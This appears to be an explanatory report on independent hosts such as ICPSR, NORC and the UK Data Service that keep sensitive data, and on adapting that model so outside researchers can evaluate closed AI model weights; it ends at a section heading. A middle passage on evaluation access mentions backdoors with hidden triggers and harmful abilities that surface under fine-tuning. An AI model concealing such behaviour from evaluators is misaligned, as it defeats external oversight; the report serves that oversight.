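# Neutral intermediaries that host sensitive data and AI models for outside researchers

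## What a neutral host is and what it does

A neutral host is an organisation that keeps a sensitive asset for its owner, lets approved outside researchers study it, and releases their results without releasing the asset. The owner is the agency, company or researcher that controls the asset and could refuse access to it. The outside researchers want to learn something from the asset that the owner has not published. The host is independent of both and has no stake in the findings. Data archives have done this work for decades with records about people and firms. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether a similar body could hold the most advanced AI models, which many developers keep private, while outsiders check the developers' claims about them.

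Owners usually have decent reasons for refusing to publish. A full health survey could expose the people who answered it, and an AI developer that posted its best model online would be giving away its main product. But when owners refuse, everyone else has to rely on the owner's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI developers, describes this as companies "grading their own homework", an approach with a mixed record in many industries. The simplest remedy is to give copies to a few trusted outsiders, but nobody can reliably get a copy back.

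### Copies, owner-run access and third-party access

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health information on about half a million volunteers, tried the first approach on a large scale. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data without names and other identifiers, under a contract that required them to delete the data when their project ended. A report by UK Biobank's own oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026) found that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the policy changed in 2024, and that about 700 never confirmed deletion after their contracts ran out. Journals commonly require researchers to post their analysis code on public sites such as GitHub, and researchers occasionally uploaded participants' records with the code by accident, which let anyone copy them.

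By September 2026 the charity UK Biobank was hiring two outside firms, KPMG and BSI, to gather evidence of data deletion at about 1,000 institutions. Its procurement notice, *Data deletion Inspections* (2026), justifies skipping a competitive tender by citing "extreme and unavoidable urgency". Even when inspectors can establish that a file is no longer on a server, it is much harder for them to establish that nobody copied it first.

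A data owner can make copies safer to share by making them less accurate or detailed. Statistical agencies publish files that group incomes into bands or replace every high income with a single ceiling value, and thousands of social scientists use them. Lane and Shipp (2007), in *Using a Remote Access Data Enclave for Data Dissemination*, object that agencies seldom tell researchers how far such edits might distort an analysis. As a warning, they cite two political scientists who ran one model on three versions of UK budget data. The first version gave an insignificant result in the wrong direction, the second an insignificant result in the right direction, and the third confirmed the model. The versions differed in their accounting adjustments, not in privacy edits, so the case shows only that data quality can decide a finding, not how much confidentiality edits distort one.

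In the second arrangement, the owner keeps the asset and brings researchers to it. The US Census Bureau's Research Data Centers worked this way when Lane and Shipp described them. Getting access often took six to twelve months or longer, and researchers then had to travel to the centre and work inside it. Under a 2001 agreement between the Bureau and the tax authority, the main purpose of any access had to be improving the Bureau's own data products, with research secondary. Lane and Shipp were presenting a rival service, so they were not neutral about the delays, but the condition is a matter of record. Owner-run access means the owner no longer has to track down copies, but the owner still decides which questions researchers may ask.

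UK Biobank has since moved to this second arrangement too. In 2020 it opened a cloud platform where researchers analyse the data in place, and in 2024 it made the platform the default. The outside company that supplies the platform is not a neutral host, because UK Biobank sets the terms and decides who gets an account.

The third arrangement puts a separate body between the owners and the researchers. The Private Capital Research Institute, for example, collects confidential records from investment firms for academic study, and for more than a decade it has kept them with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Josh Lerner, a Harvard professor and one of the institute's leaders, says in NORC's *Enclave Evolution* that this lets the institute assure the firms that their data are both secure and open to academic research. The firms and the academics don't have to take each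 other's word for how the data are kept, but both have to trust NORC. How far that trust is justified depends on which jobs the host has taken on.

### Four functions

A host may perform up to four functions:

- Custody is physical and legal control of the copy on which researchers work.
- Admission is the decision about which people and which projects get in.
- Output review is the check on results before they leave.
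- Protecting the right to publish means ensuring that researchers can report whatever passes that check, including findings the owner dislikes.

One body can hold some of these and not others, so a host's neutrality has to be judged separately on each of the four. SecureLab is the locked-down computing environment (or enclave) of the UK Data Service, Britain's main social science repository. Its staff keep the data and screen the results, but data owners approve the research projects, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. SecureLab is therefore a third party on custody and output review but not on admission, where the owner has a veto. That may do little harm where the owner is a survey funder who wants the data used. It would matter a good deal if the owner were a company and the project tested the company's claims, because the company could turn down awkward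 projects however carefully SecureLab kept the data.

UK Biobank is an example of a host that had custody of data but did not review outputs. Its policy and some technical controls stopped researchers from downloading participants' records from its platform. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained what they were supposed to. In March 2026, *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, by the campaign group medConfidential, described a secure environment "seemingly without output checking". The next month, UK Biobank learned of three listings offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered tables of participant-level data and then exported them. It also believes that no sale took place, and it knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their cooperation.

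UK Biobank already knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the health service and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks existed, and it was buying an automated checking system when the listings appeared. In the meantime it had let everything else run. On 23 April it closed the platform and wrote to 28,582 researchers, whose running analyses stopped midway. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), the chief executive's notice to users, set out a phased return from September, with no downloads of results at first, then manual checks with limited capacity, then automated checks by early 2027. A notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) still describes a staged reopening. Researchers lost months of work because output review was added after the event, which is a fair argument for settling it before the first user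 logs in.

Output review and the right to publish are easily confused, and an owner has some reason to confuse them. Reviewers at a data archive check only whether a table or a note could reveal a person or a firm. An owner who does the reviewing may also consider whether a result would harm its reputation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists both leaked security details and reputational damage from worrying findings among the harms a developer might fear from giving outsiders deeper access to a model. A company that may withhold results on security grounds will sometimes be tempted to withhold them to protect its reputation. Protecting the right to publish is therefore a separate, fourth function. Somebody other than the owner must be able to say that a result is safe to release and that it can't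 be withheld just because it is unwelcome.

### The archives that do this work

One of the oldest of these institutions, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR) at the University of Michigan, dates from 1962, when hardly anyone wanted its data. According to Hauptmann's *Rediscovering the Early History of Social Scientific Data Centers in the US*, it grew out of voter surveys that the university had run since 1948. Most social scientists then doubted that reanalysing someone else's survey was proper research. Warren Miller, a founder, toured American campuses asking colleges to join and pay for the service. Membership fees did not cover the costs, but grants of just under $1 million from the National Science Foundation between 1963 and 1969 kept the consortium going and let it expand.

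Hauptmann also traces an early case of company data in academic hands. In 1947 the pollster Elmo Roper donated his firm's surveys to Williams College, and the Roper Center for Public Opinion Research grew from that gift. Roper gave his data away, but owners who want to keep control of an asset while researchers use it pose a harder problem. ICPSR later took on that problem with its restricted-use data, which it releases only to approved researchers under contract because someone could identify the people in the records. ICPSR's *Data Enclaves* describes two settings for using the most sensitive restricted-use data. In the virtual enclave, researchers log in from their own computers to a remote machine from which they cannot download, copy or email anything. The other setting is a room in Ann Arbor, which researchers must visit to use about 50 studies on subjects such as prison inmates and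 victims of violence.

The British counterpart opened in 1967 at the University of Essex, as the Social Science Research Council Data Bank. Essex had asked the Council for £33,000 over five years, including £1,000 a year for magnetic tape. UK Data Archive's *Across the Decades* quotes a recommendation about the archive's independence, made before the first tape arrived, that it have a very close relationship with the Council, "short of direct control". Government departments began depositing their surveys in the 1970s. The archive is now called the UK Data Archive, and since 2012 it has been the lead partner in the UK Data Service, which it runs with the universities of Manchester and Edinburgh, University College London and the technology body Jisc. The UK Data Service has been accredited since 2020 under the Digital Economy Act 2017, which governs researchers' use of much British government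 data.

NORC's Data Enclave came last, and its builders meant it to be an enclave from the start. Julia Lane, then an economist at NORC, was tired of choosing between public files with the useful detail stripped out and trips of hundreds of miles to a secure site. In 2006, she and colleagues worked with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to build a remote workspace for the agency's confidential data on businesses. Researchers got full access in July 2007, and Lane and Shipp wrote that month that it "remains to be seen" whether the idea would succeed. NORC now reports more than 1,000 researchers and more than 100 clients on a promotional page. These figures show that data owners keep paying for the service, which is some evidence that a third party can win their confidence, but they don't show how often researchers failed to get in or to get their results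 out.

### The Five Safes

All three institutions use roughly the same vocabulary to describe their controls, or have helped shape it. The UK Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes in 2003 to describe its own secure research facility. The scheme had four headings at first. The fifth, safe data, was added in 2007, when people wanted to apply the scheme to data that were already partly anonymous. As Ritchie explains in *The 'Five Safes'*, each heading stands for a question about a proposed use of data.

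| Heading | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | UK Biobank approves only health research in the public interest. |
| Safe people | Will these researchers use the data properly? | Lane and Shipp describe how NORC screens researchers and trains them in confidentiality law and ethics. |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | In the on-site enclave at ICPSR, the computer has no internet connection and a staff member is always present. |
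| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal someone? | UK Biobank removes names, addresses and health service numbers. |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | ICPSR staff review all output and notes before a visitor may use them elsewhere. |

Ritchie advises taking the questions one at a time. Someone deciding whether a project is appropriate should assume that suitable people and facilities can be found, rather than let the answer depend on who is asking. The owner or host looks at the five answers together only afterwards. Safety under each heading is a matter of degree, so a weak control in one place can be acceptable if another is strong. For example, when anyone may download a file, there are no controls on people or projects and protection depends entirely on how little the data reveal, whereas records kept in a locked room can be far more revealing.

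Ritchie acknowledges that the Five Safes scheme helps organise decisions but does not specify which projects an owner should accept or how much risk is too much. An organisation can therefore adopt it sincerely and still leave a gap in its safeguards. UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes, but it had no check on outputs. Its vetting of people also failed. In two of the three cases, someone who was not registered on the project got in through a registered colleague's account, which no application form would have caught. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that initial approval is not enough and that whoever grants access must supervise it for as long as the data are in use.

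The five questions have another limit, which matters more for a neutral host than for a statistics office. They cover admission (projects and people), custody (settings) and output review (outputs), but not the right to publish or who gets to answer each question. These omissions are understandable, since an owner drew up the scheme to describe its own facility. But a host could score well on all five questions and still leave the owner free to choose the researchers and suppress the findings.

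### Why a closed AI model raises the same problem

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user until the developer trains the model further. When someone types a question, the software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a series of steps, called layers, to produce a score for each fragment of text that might come next. The numbers produced along the way, called activations, are different for every input. Researchers study them for signs of what the model is representing internally, such as whether it treats a statement as honest. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, and closed if not.

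Sensitive data and AI models already overlap. UK Biobank's oversight committee worries that a researcher could train an AI model on participants' records and leave with the weights, because the right prompts might then get the model to reproduce the records. A file of weights may contain patient records even though it looks nothing like a table of patients to a reviewer.

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on the depth of access, which Charnock and colleagues sort into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may also get a version without safety training, to see what the model could do if its refusals failed. This method is limited because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and it has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours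 that only a particular trigger sets off.

Grey-box access also lets evaluators see the scores behind each output and some of the model's internal activations, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out a harmful ability that otherwise stays hidden. White-box access lets evaluators read and change all the activations, fine-tune the model towards any goal they choose, and use gradients, which measure how the output would change if a given internal number changed slightly. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks using white-box access exposed dangerous capabilities that input-output testing had missed.

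Deeper access also leaks more information about the model. Outsiders have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the scores alone, and with activations and gradients they could in principle recover some of the weights. But evaluators can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. They can send instructions through an interface to a machine that holds the weights and get back only the measurements they asked for. This is the same approach as an enclave, and it makes a host for closed models conceivable.

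Evaluators need information about how the developer built and tested a model as well as access to it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three overall grades that combine the two. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Time also limits evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 outside evaluators of Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

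Outsiders therefore face much the same problem with a closed model as with confidential data. The owner will not publish it, the owner's own tests are the main evidence about it, and a leak cannot be undone. Developers have mostly answered with the second arrangement, in which they keep the model on their own servers, choose the evaluators and decide how deep the access goes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide it. It also reports a gap between what infrastructure is possible and what exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic service on which researchers experiment with the internals of large models, comes closest to filling that gap, but it works with open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

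The comparison with data archives is weaker in two ways. First, a disclosure reviewer at ICPSR typically reads a few tables, whereas an experiment on activations can produce more numbers than a person could inspect, each containing some information about the weights. Second, the owner has more at stake in the results. A statistics office rarely loses money because an economist finds something surprising in its survey, but an AI company, like any company whose asset is being tested, might have to delay a product. Archives have less experience with such owners, although ICPSR now holds data from Meta.

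## Agreeing what the owner hands over and what it keeps

A host normally signs a deposit agreement with the owner and a use agreement with the institution that employs the researcher. The owner seldom signs the use agreement, so it has to put anything it wants from researchers into the deposit agreement first.

ICPSR's *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022) describes two kinds of deposit agreement. Owners can accept ICPSR's standard online terms, or their institution can negotiate a formal agreement with the University of Michigan. Negotiation requires time and lawyers, but it lets the owner set the conditions of release and the content of the use agreement, and it commits ICPSR to monitoring researchers and enforcing the terms. ICPSR's staff still make some decisions, including whether to restrict access when an owner asks for it (ICPSR, 2025).

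### Ownership and permitted uses

A host doesn't need to own the asset. Under the UK Data Service's *Deposit Licence Agreement* (2024), the owner keeps the copyright and grants the University of Essex a free, non-exclusive licence to hold the data, copy them and provide access. Because the licence is non-exclusive, the owner can also deposit the data elsewhere. ICPSR's self-publishing service, openICPSR, also takes a non-exclusive licence, but its *FAQs* describe the licence as irrevocable and perpetual. A permanent licence suits researchers, who may want to check a finding ten years later, but the owner of a commercially valuable asset is unlikely to grant one.

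A well-drafted licence includes a named successor to the host, so the owner knows who would hold its asset if the host closed. If the University of Essex ceased to exist, for example, its licence would pass to the Economic and Social Research Council, the public body that funds the service.

The agreement should also settle who owns what others add to the data. The UK Data Service keeps the copyright in its own additions, such as user guides. At NORC, Lane and Shipp planned to add researchers' code and corrections to shared documentation, credit them by name, and give the most active contributors discounts on storage or output review. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which owned the data, would get better documentation in return for sharing them.

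The main choice about permitted uses is whether to allow research in general or only a specific project. ICPSR's *Restricted Data Use Agreement* (2018) limits use to the project described in the application. It also forbids researchers to identify anyone, or to link the data to another dataset without written approval. ICPSR's redistribution policy now also covers giving data to language models that retain the data or train on it. Permission for a single project gives the owner more control, but researchers have to go back to the host when their question changes.

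Purpose clauses cause trouble when they are copied from a different setting. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, surveys people with science degrees and bars researchers from using its data for any "administrative, regulatory, or commercial purpose", or to change the "public perception of any individual" (NCSES, 2022). These terms sensibly protect survey respondents. But if a company copied them into an agreement for testing its product and replaced "any individual" with its own name, a critical finding would be a breach of contract and no regulator could act on the results.

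### Who approves projects

Owners can veto projects in the UK Data Service's SecureLab, but the licence lets them delegate that power to a nominee. ICPSR's staff usually approve applications themselves, generally within two to four weeks of receiving a complete one.

ICPSR has also used an outside committee. *Restricting data's use* (Akmon and Jekielek, 2019) describes a survey of American Indian and Alaska Native children in Head Start, a US preschool programme. Because the survey's sponsor had made agreements with the participating tribal communities, a committee of community representatives and researchers experienced in such work reviews each project, including the plan for sharing its findings, before ICPSR releases any data.

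Owners are most reassured when they give approval themselves, but this option reassures readers of the results least. A host's staff can be quicker and more neutral, but they may not know the subject. A committee adds a step but includes people who know the subject. It looks like the best choice for a company's asset, as long as the company doesn't appoint the members.

An approval clause with no grounds for refusal and no deadline is a bad sign, because the owner can then block a project by not answering. The UK Data Service has a useful rule for a related case. If it asks a depositor to change the access conditions and hears nothing for 30 days, it may treat the request as granted. The same rule could apply to projects. (How a host checks the researchers themselves is a matter for the next section.)

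### Versions, withdrawal and deletion

Each time a depositor updates a dataset, openICPSR gives it a new version and a new permanent identifier. Earlier versions stay available unless the depositor removes them. An owner may prefer to overwrite the old file, particularly if it exposed someone, but then nobody can repeat an analysis of it. If an agreement refers only to "the data" without specifying a version, the parties may later disagree about which version researchers studied.

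Files in the same study may need different access conditions. Another Head Start study included a file describing each centre's neighbourhood, which a reader might have combined with public records to identify the centre. The data producers would release that file only inside ICPSR's virtual enclave. According to Akmon and Jekielek, ICPSR's systems could not easily set a separate rule for one file, so staff had to create, in effect, two versions of the study.

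Either side can end the UK Data Service's licence on six months' written notice, or at once if the other side fails to put right a breach within 30 days. On openICPSR, a depositor can't revoke the licence but can "unpublish" the files, which stops downloads but leaves a public record that the data existed. Owners need to be able to withdraw data because they may discover a confidentiality problem after depositing it. But if an owner can withdraw at any time, it has close to a veto over findings, because it can stop a project that starts to go badly for it. Six months' notice makes this harder, but the UK licence doesn't provide for approved projects to finish. A company's deposit agreement should let them finish and allow immediate suspension only for a security problem.

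When the agreement ends, the UK Data Archive must delete or return personal data unless the law requires it to keep them. Researchers who have downloaded restricted-use data from ICPSR must destroy their copies and send in a notarised statement saying so. UK Biobank's roughly 700 missing confirmations suggest that such promises are unreliable on a large scale. For data used inside its virtual enclave, ICPSR just ends the researcher's access.

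A clause that requires the host to delete "the file" may leave several copies in existence. ICPSR's destruction requirement also covers what it calls derivatives, which include copies, subsets and any results that could expose someone. Backups are easy to forget. ICPSR keeps backup tapes of its secure system and moves some to a second site.

### Liability for a breach

Under its licence, the UK Data Service is not liable for loss of or damage to the data and has no duty to sue anyone on the depositor's behalf. A publicly funded archive has good reason to limit its liability, since one large claim could force it to close. If the data are personal, the archive must tell the owner promptly about a breach and let the owner inspect the archive or send an auditor.

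ICPSR passes much of the risk to researchers' institutions. They must report unauthorised use within five business days and cover the University of Michigan's losses, except where the university was negligent. This protects the university as host but does little for the data's owner. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign aid agency, addressed this when it placed data with ICPSR. ICPSR's *Restricted Data Use Agreement for Restricted Data in the Virtual Data Enclave* lets the agency take legal action directly against a researcher or institution that breaks the terms.

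Owners can quickly test a liability clause by asking who pays if the host's own staff make a mistake. Under the UK licence, it seems that nobody has to pay, except as data protection law requires. An owner might accept that for a survey but is unlikely to accept it for an asset worth billions.

### Publications

An owner can ask to be told about publications, to check them for confidential information, or to approve them. ICPSR's standard use agreement requires researchers to cite the data and list their papers each year, and gives the owner no right of approval. NCSES asks to see papers before researchers submit them, but can stop publication only if a paper might identify someone. It generally clears papers within a week. Researchers must also state that the National Science Foundation, which NCSES is part of, does not endorse their conclusions. A disclaimer like this is an easy way for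 an owner to distance itself from a finding without suppressing it.

NCSES's paperwork also contains a drafting error. Under its guide, researchers should send a paper at least 14 days before submission, but the licence attached to the guide requires 45 days, so someone who followed the guide could break the licence.

When the owner is a company, the more serious fault would be letting it remove "confidential information" that it can define later. The company can reasonably ask a reviewer to look for trade secrets, but the parties should list the kinds of secret in advance and set a deadline after which silence counts as clearance.

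### From locked rooms to a remote enclave

Contracts alone did not persuade statistical agencies to let researchers work remotely. Lane and Shipp asked the heads of US and foreign agencies why they hesitated. A major reason was that the agencies could not guarantee that remote researchers would protect the data, and so could not reassure the people and firms that had supplied it. NORC therefore combined technical, legal and organisational protections so that no single measure had to be sufficient. Staff screened and trained researchers, deleted obvious identifiers and gave access only through a secure system.

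An enclave also makes a contract easier to enforce. If the contract forbids copying, for example, the enclave can block downloads and record what users do. Howison, Angell and colleagues point out in *Protecting Sensitive Data with Secure Data Enclaves* that the owner can see and audit how others use its data, which is hard to achieve through even a good data-sharing contract.

In the first decades of NCSES's surveys of people with doctorates, researchers had to travel to a federal building to use the records. Later they could get the records on CD-ROM under licence, but could open the discs only in a locked room that inspectors might visit unannounced, according to NORC's *National Science Foundation Secure Data Access Facility*. In 2019 a remote facility inside NORC's enclave replaced the licensed copies.

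The rules changed with the technology. The contents list of the NSF (2008) licensing guide includes a section on handling, storing and transporting the data. The 2022 guide has no such section, and the common violations it lists include working from an unapproved location and losing control of the device that generates login codes. Both are real lapses, but an administrator can cancel a login device, which isn't possible with a copied disc.

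The licence in the 2022 guide still refers to computer tapes, diskettes and CD-ROMs, and still requires licensees to return data that now stay at NORC. This suggests that no one has reread the licence since the arrangement changed.

NORC reports that the facility supports almost 300 researchers and has enabled more than 150 research products. NCSES's *Supporting Statement Part A*, a 2026 filing about its security paperwork, gives current demand as about 20 newly approved applications and 90 continuing users a year. NORC's larger figure may include past users. Neither source gives numbers for the CD-ROM period, so it isn't clear how much the move increased use. NCSES still decides who gets a licence, so the move did not make admission independent.

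### Protection by statute and by contract

NCSES can back its licence with criminal penalties. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018, covers information that people or organisations give a federal agency for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. Under its provisions in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, an official or agent who has sworn to keep the pledge and wilfully breaks it commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. An agency can designate outsiders as its agents by contract, and NCSES requires everyone who uses its confidential data to become one.

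People who answer a survey cannot negotiate a contract, and they would struggle to find out who leaked their answers. Congress also found that falling trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete, so the Act assures those who supply information, including businesses, that agencies will not use it against them.

A company that deposits an asset with a university usually has little legal protection beyond its contract. It can sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction, but ICPSR has institutions acknowledge that money may not make up for a breach of confidentiality. An injunction can't retrieve a file that strangers have copied, and people who never signed the contract are not bound by it. Trade secret law applies to some of them, and in the United States deliberate theft of a trade secret can be a crime. But the company would have to make its case after the loss.

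An owner with weak legal protection has reason to demand more control. It may want to approve every project, read every paper and withdraw whenever it likes, and each of those rights makes the host less independent. Some companies have still agreed to terms and deposited data, as Meta has with ICPSR. A statute does not guarantee that owners will cooperate, either. Lane and Shipp reported in 2007 that many US agencies had severely restricted or ended researchers' access, citing cost.

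Extending CIPSEA to company assets under audit would not work well. The Act bars agencies from disclosing identifiable information for anything but statistical purposes unless the supplier consents. An audit that could not name the company, or lead to any action against it, would have little use. A statute for audits could copy the Act's penalties for leaking secrets, but it would have to drop the promise that the information will never be used against its supplier.

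### Turning a dataset agreement into one for model weights

The table below shows a hypothetical agreement in which an AI developer deposits the weights of a closed model with a university host so that outside researchers can test the developer's claims. The hash in the row on version identity is a short fingerprint computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash.

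| Clause | For a dataset | For model weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The owner keeps its rights and grants a non-exclusive licence. | The same. | Carries over |
| Project approval | The owner, the host or a committee decides. | A committee that the developer does not appoint decides within 30 days. | Carries over |
| Publication | Reviewers look only for details that could identify someone. | Reviewers look only for secrets on an agreed list, by a fixed date. | Carries over, with a new list |
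| Deletion | The host deletes or returns the data, including backups. | The same, but the host keeps the hash and the test records. | Carries over |
| Permitted uses | Researchers may not identify people. | Researchers may not reconstruct the weights or train a rival model. They may report problems to regulators. | Changes |
| Version identity | Each version has a permanent identifier. | The host records a hash of the weights, plus the filters, instructions and settings that go with them. | Changes |
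| Fine-tuned copies | Copies and subsets count as derivatives. | Fine-tuned copies count as derivatives and never leave the enclave. | Changes |
| Safeguards removed for testing | One sensitive file can have stricter conditions than the rest. | Named researchers use this version on an isolated machine, and the host deletes it after the test. | Changes |
| Withdrawal | Either side gives six months' notice. | Approved projects may finish. Only a security problem justifies immediate suspension. | Changes |
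| Breach | Researchers report within five business days. | Everyone reports within hours, and the host insures itself up to an agreed sum. | Changes |
| Volume of output | No clause. | The host caps how much data can leave each day. | New |
| Dangerous findings | No clause. | Researchers warn the developer and a named public body, then wait a fixed time before publishing. | New |
| Software | No clause. | The developer supplies the code that runs the model, and the host may inspect it. | New |

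A matching hash shows that researchers tested the file the developer deposited, but not that customers are using the same file. The developer should therefore have to state which public product the deposit corresponds to and tell the host when that product changes. Otherwise the host could spend a year testing a model that has been withdrawn.

The clause on removed safeguards should depend on what a copy of the model can do, regardless of who made it, because researchers allowed to fine-tune the model could remove the safeguards themselves.

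Fine-tuned copies are the hardest case. ICPSR requires researchers to destroy the data but exempts their scholarly work, since an article need not contain any confidential records. A fine-tuned model is also a product of research, but the same exemption can't apply because anyone who takes the model has most of what the developer wanted to protect. Researchers could instead keep their training data and code, which the host could use to rebuild the model if someone disputes the result. That works only while the host still has the original weights, so the developer would have to leave them in place for an agreed period after publication, perhaps a year.

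## Admitting researchers and releasing their results

Researchers can apply once the owner and the host have signed a deposit agreement. Suppose a sociologist at an American university wants to know which adults move back in with their parents after losing a job, and only a survey in ICPSR's virtual enclave has enough detail. She and her results are imaginary, but the rules she has to follow are ICPSR's real ones.

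### Applying to ICPSR

ICPSR runs several specialist archives, which process their own applications. Its archive for population research, DSDR, starts with an online form about the project and the datasets it needs. According to ICPSR's *The VDE Application Process*, the sociologist must then email four kinds of document:

- a use agreement bearing her signature and that of an official who can sign contracts for her university
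- proof that an institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research on people, has approved the project or exempted it
- a confidentiality pledge from each member of her team
- a security plan from each member, with the full address of the room where that person will work

The archive for addiction research has stricter requirements. Under ICPSR's *Virtual Data Enclave (VDE) User Guide* (2025), the lead researcher must have a doctorate or similar terminal degree and experience with restricted-use data. The project description, limited to 3,800 characters, must explain why other data would not be sufficient. Researchers who want the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election data must also submit a full application, according to SOMAR, ICPSR's social media archive.

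ICPSR leaves ethics review to the university's board, and an employer without a board has to find an accredited outside one. ICPSR's staff mostly check security and paperwork. ICPSR tells applicants for restricted-use downloads that it does not evaluate the scientific merit of their questions. This narrow check will let some weak projects through, but it gives staff few grounds for refusing a project because someone might dislike the results.

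Paperwork errors are the usual reason applications fail. DSDR warns that few applications are flawless the first time and that initial rejection is common. The project title on the form has to match the title on the ethics approval, and deans and heads of department rarely have authority to sign for the university. If the team includes people from two universities, each university must sign its own agreement.

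A longer delay begins when lawyers at the researcher's university want to change the agreement. An application held up this way is typically complete except for one signature. ICPSR intends the terms to be the same for everyone, and the University of Michigan can refuse any change. Reviewing a proposed change can add several months, and the researcher's university has to ask again for each new project, even if Michigan accepted the same changes last time.

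The addiction archive also requires the sociologist and her colleagues to watch a training video and take a quiz every year. Access lasts two years, and she can renew it. If she moves to another university, the agreement ends for the whole team, and anyone who wants to continue needs a new lead researcher and a new agreement.

### Working in the enclave

The sociologist logs in with a password and a second device, usually her phone, and a Windows desktop running on a server in Michigan opens on her screen. The software in ICPSR's *Virtual Data Enclave* includes R, Stata, SAS, SPSS and Matlab, which cover most of what social scientists use. The machine has about as much memory as an ordinary laptop, 16 gigabytes, which is plenty for a survey but far too little for a large AI model.

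The desktop has no internet connection, so the researcher can't download add-on packages. ICPSR keeps copies of the main public collections of R and Stata packages inside the enclave. For any other package, she emails a link to the staff, who add it by hand. She also has to email her own code to the staff, who check it before uploading it.

The usual problem at this stage is missing software. Researchers first notice it when a script fails to load a package. Much later, a paper may use an older method because the software for the newer one wasn't installed. ICPSR is unlikely to add software that few people request, so researchers with unusual methods should check the list of available software before they apply.

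Team members can read each other's unreleased results in a shared project folder, even if they work at different universities. They may not discuss those results by email, and sending even one statistic to ICPSR's staff breaks the agreement. ICPSR also forbids photographs, screenshots and handwritten notes, and treats any violation of the enclave's rules as a data breach. Researchers working from home must keep the door closed and the screen out of sight of the windows. The software can block downloads but can't prevent handwritten notes, so the protection still depends partly on researchers' honesty.

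The archives' rules can differ even for the same enclave. DSDR approves one address per person and must approve any other address before that person works there. The addiction archive requires notice of a new office only if it is outside the university that signed the agreement. A researcher used to the addiction archive's rules could easily break DSDR's by moving to another office on the same corridor.

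### Getting a table out

The sociologist's main result is a table of 750 people who lost a job.

| Age | Moved back | Did not move back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 46 | 154 | 200 |
| 30–44 | 23 | 277 | 300 |
| 45–59 | 6 | 244 | 250 |
| Total | 75 | 675 | 750 |

One cell contains only six people. A neighbour or colleague might recognise someone in such a small group and then learn something new about them from the rest of the results. DSDR's general minimum is 10 people per cell, but individual studies can set their own rules.

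Deleting the 6 would not hide it, because anyone could subtract 244 from 250. The sociologist would also have to delete at least three other numbers, such as the 244 and the two counts in the row above. DSDR requires her to merge rows or columns instead.

| Age | Moved back | Did not move back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 46 | 154 | 200 |
| 30–59 | 29 | 521 | 550 |
| Total | 75 | 675 | 750 |

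This version is safe only if the 30–44 row doesn't appear anywhere else in her paper. If it does, a reader can subtract 23 from 29 and recover the 6. DSDR therefore also forbids sets of tables that together reveal a small cell.

Merging the age groups hides the difference between them. In the first table, 7.7 per cent of people aged 30–44 moved back, compared with 2.4 per cent of those aged 45–59. The second table shows only the combined figure of 5.3 per cent. The sociologist could still report how the chance of moving back changes with age by fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates the relationship across all 750 people. That sample is above DSDR's minimum of 50 for a regression.

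Other hosts set different minimums. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey at the same university, sets its minimum cell size at 11. Its *Material Export Rules* also forbid percentages from which a reader could work out a smaller number. A cell of 10 would therefore pass at DSDR but not at the Health and Retirement Study. The risk to the people in the cell hardly depends on which office reviews it, so these thresholds are best understood as conventions.

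ICPSR's reviewers check more than tables. They reject scatterplots because each dot represents a person, and they require the counts behind each histogram. DSDR also limits how closely a statistical model may fit the data, since a model that fits almost perfectly can reproduce individual records. Code needs clearance too, because a programmer may have typed a respondent's details into it. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) gives the example of a comment that mentions "John Doe".

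To request a review, the sociologist puts her files in a designated folder and emails the staff. DSDR asks for final versions of no more than 100 pages that label every variable and give the number of people behind each statistic. The addiction archive also asks for a memo. It handles one request at a time and discourages researchers from sending several together. Reviewers often ask for changes, and the revised files need a second review. Once staff have cleared a result, she can publish it or show it to anyone.

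DSDR publishes its general rules, but the addiction archive tells researchers never to reveal its requirements for a dataset. This secrecy may make it harder to deduce a hidden number, but readers also can't tell whether a researcher left out a category by choice or because a reviewer insisted. That ambiguity would be a weakness in an audit of a company.

### SecureLab and accreditation

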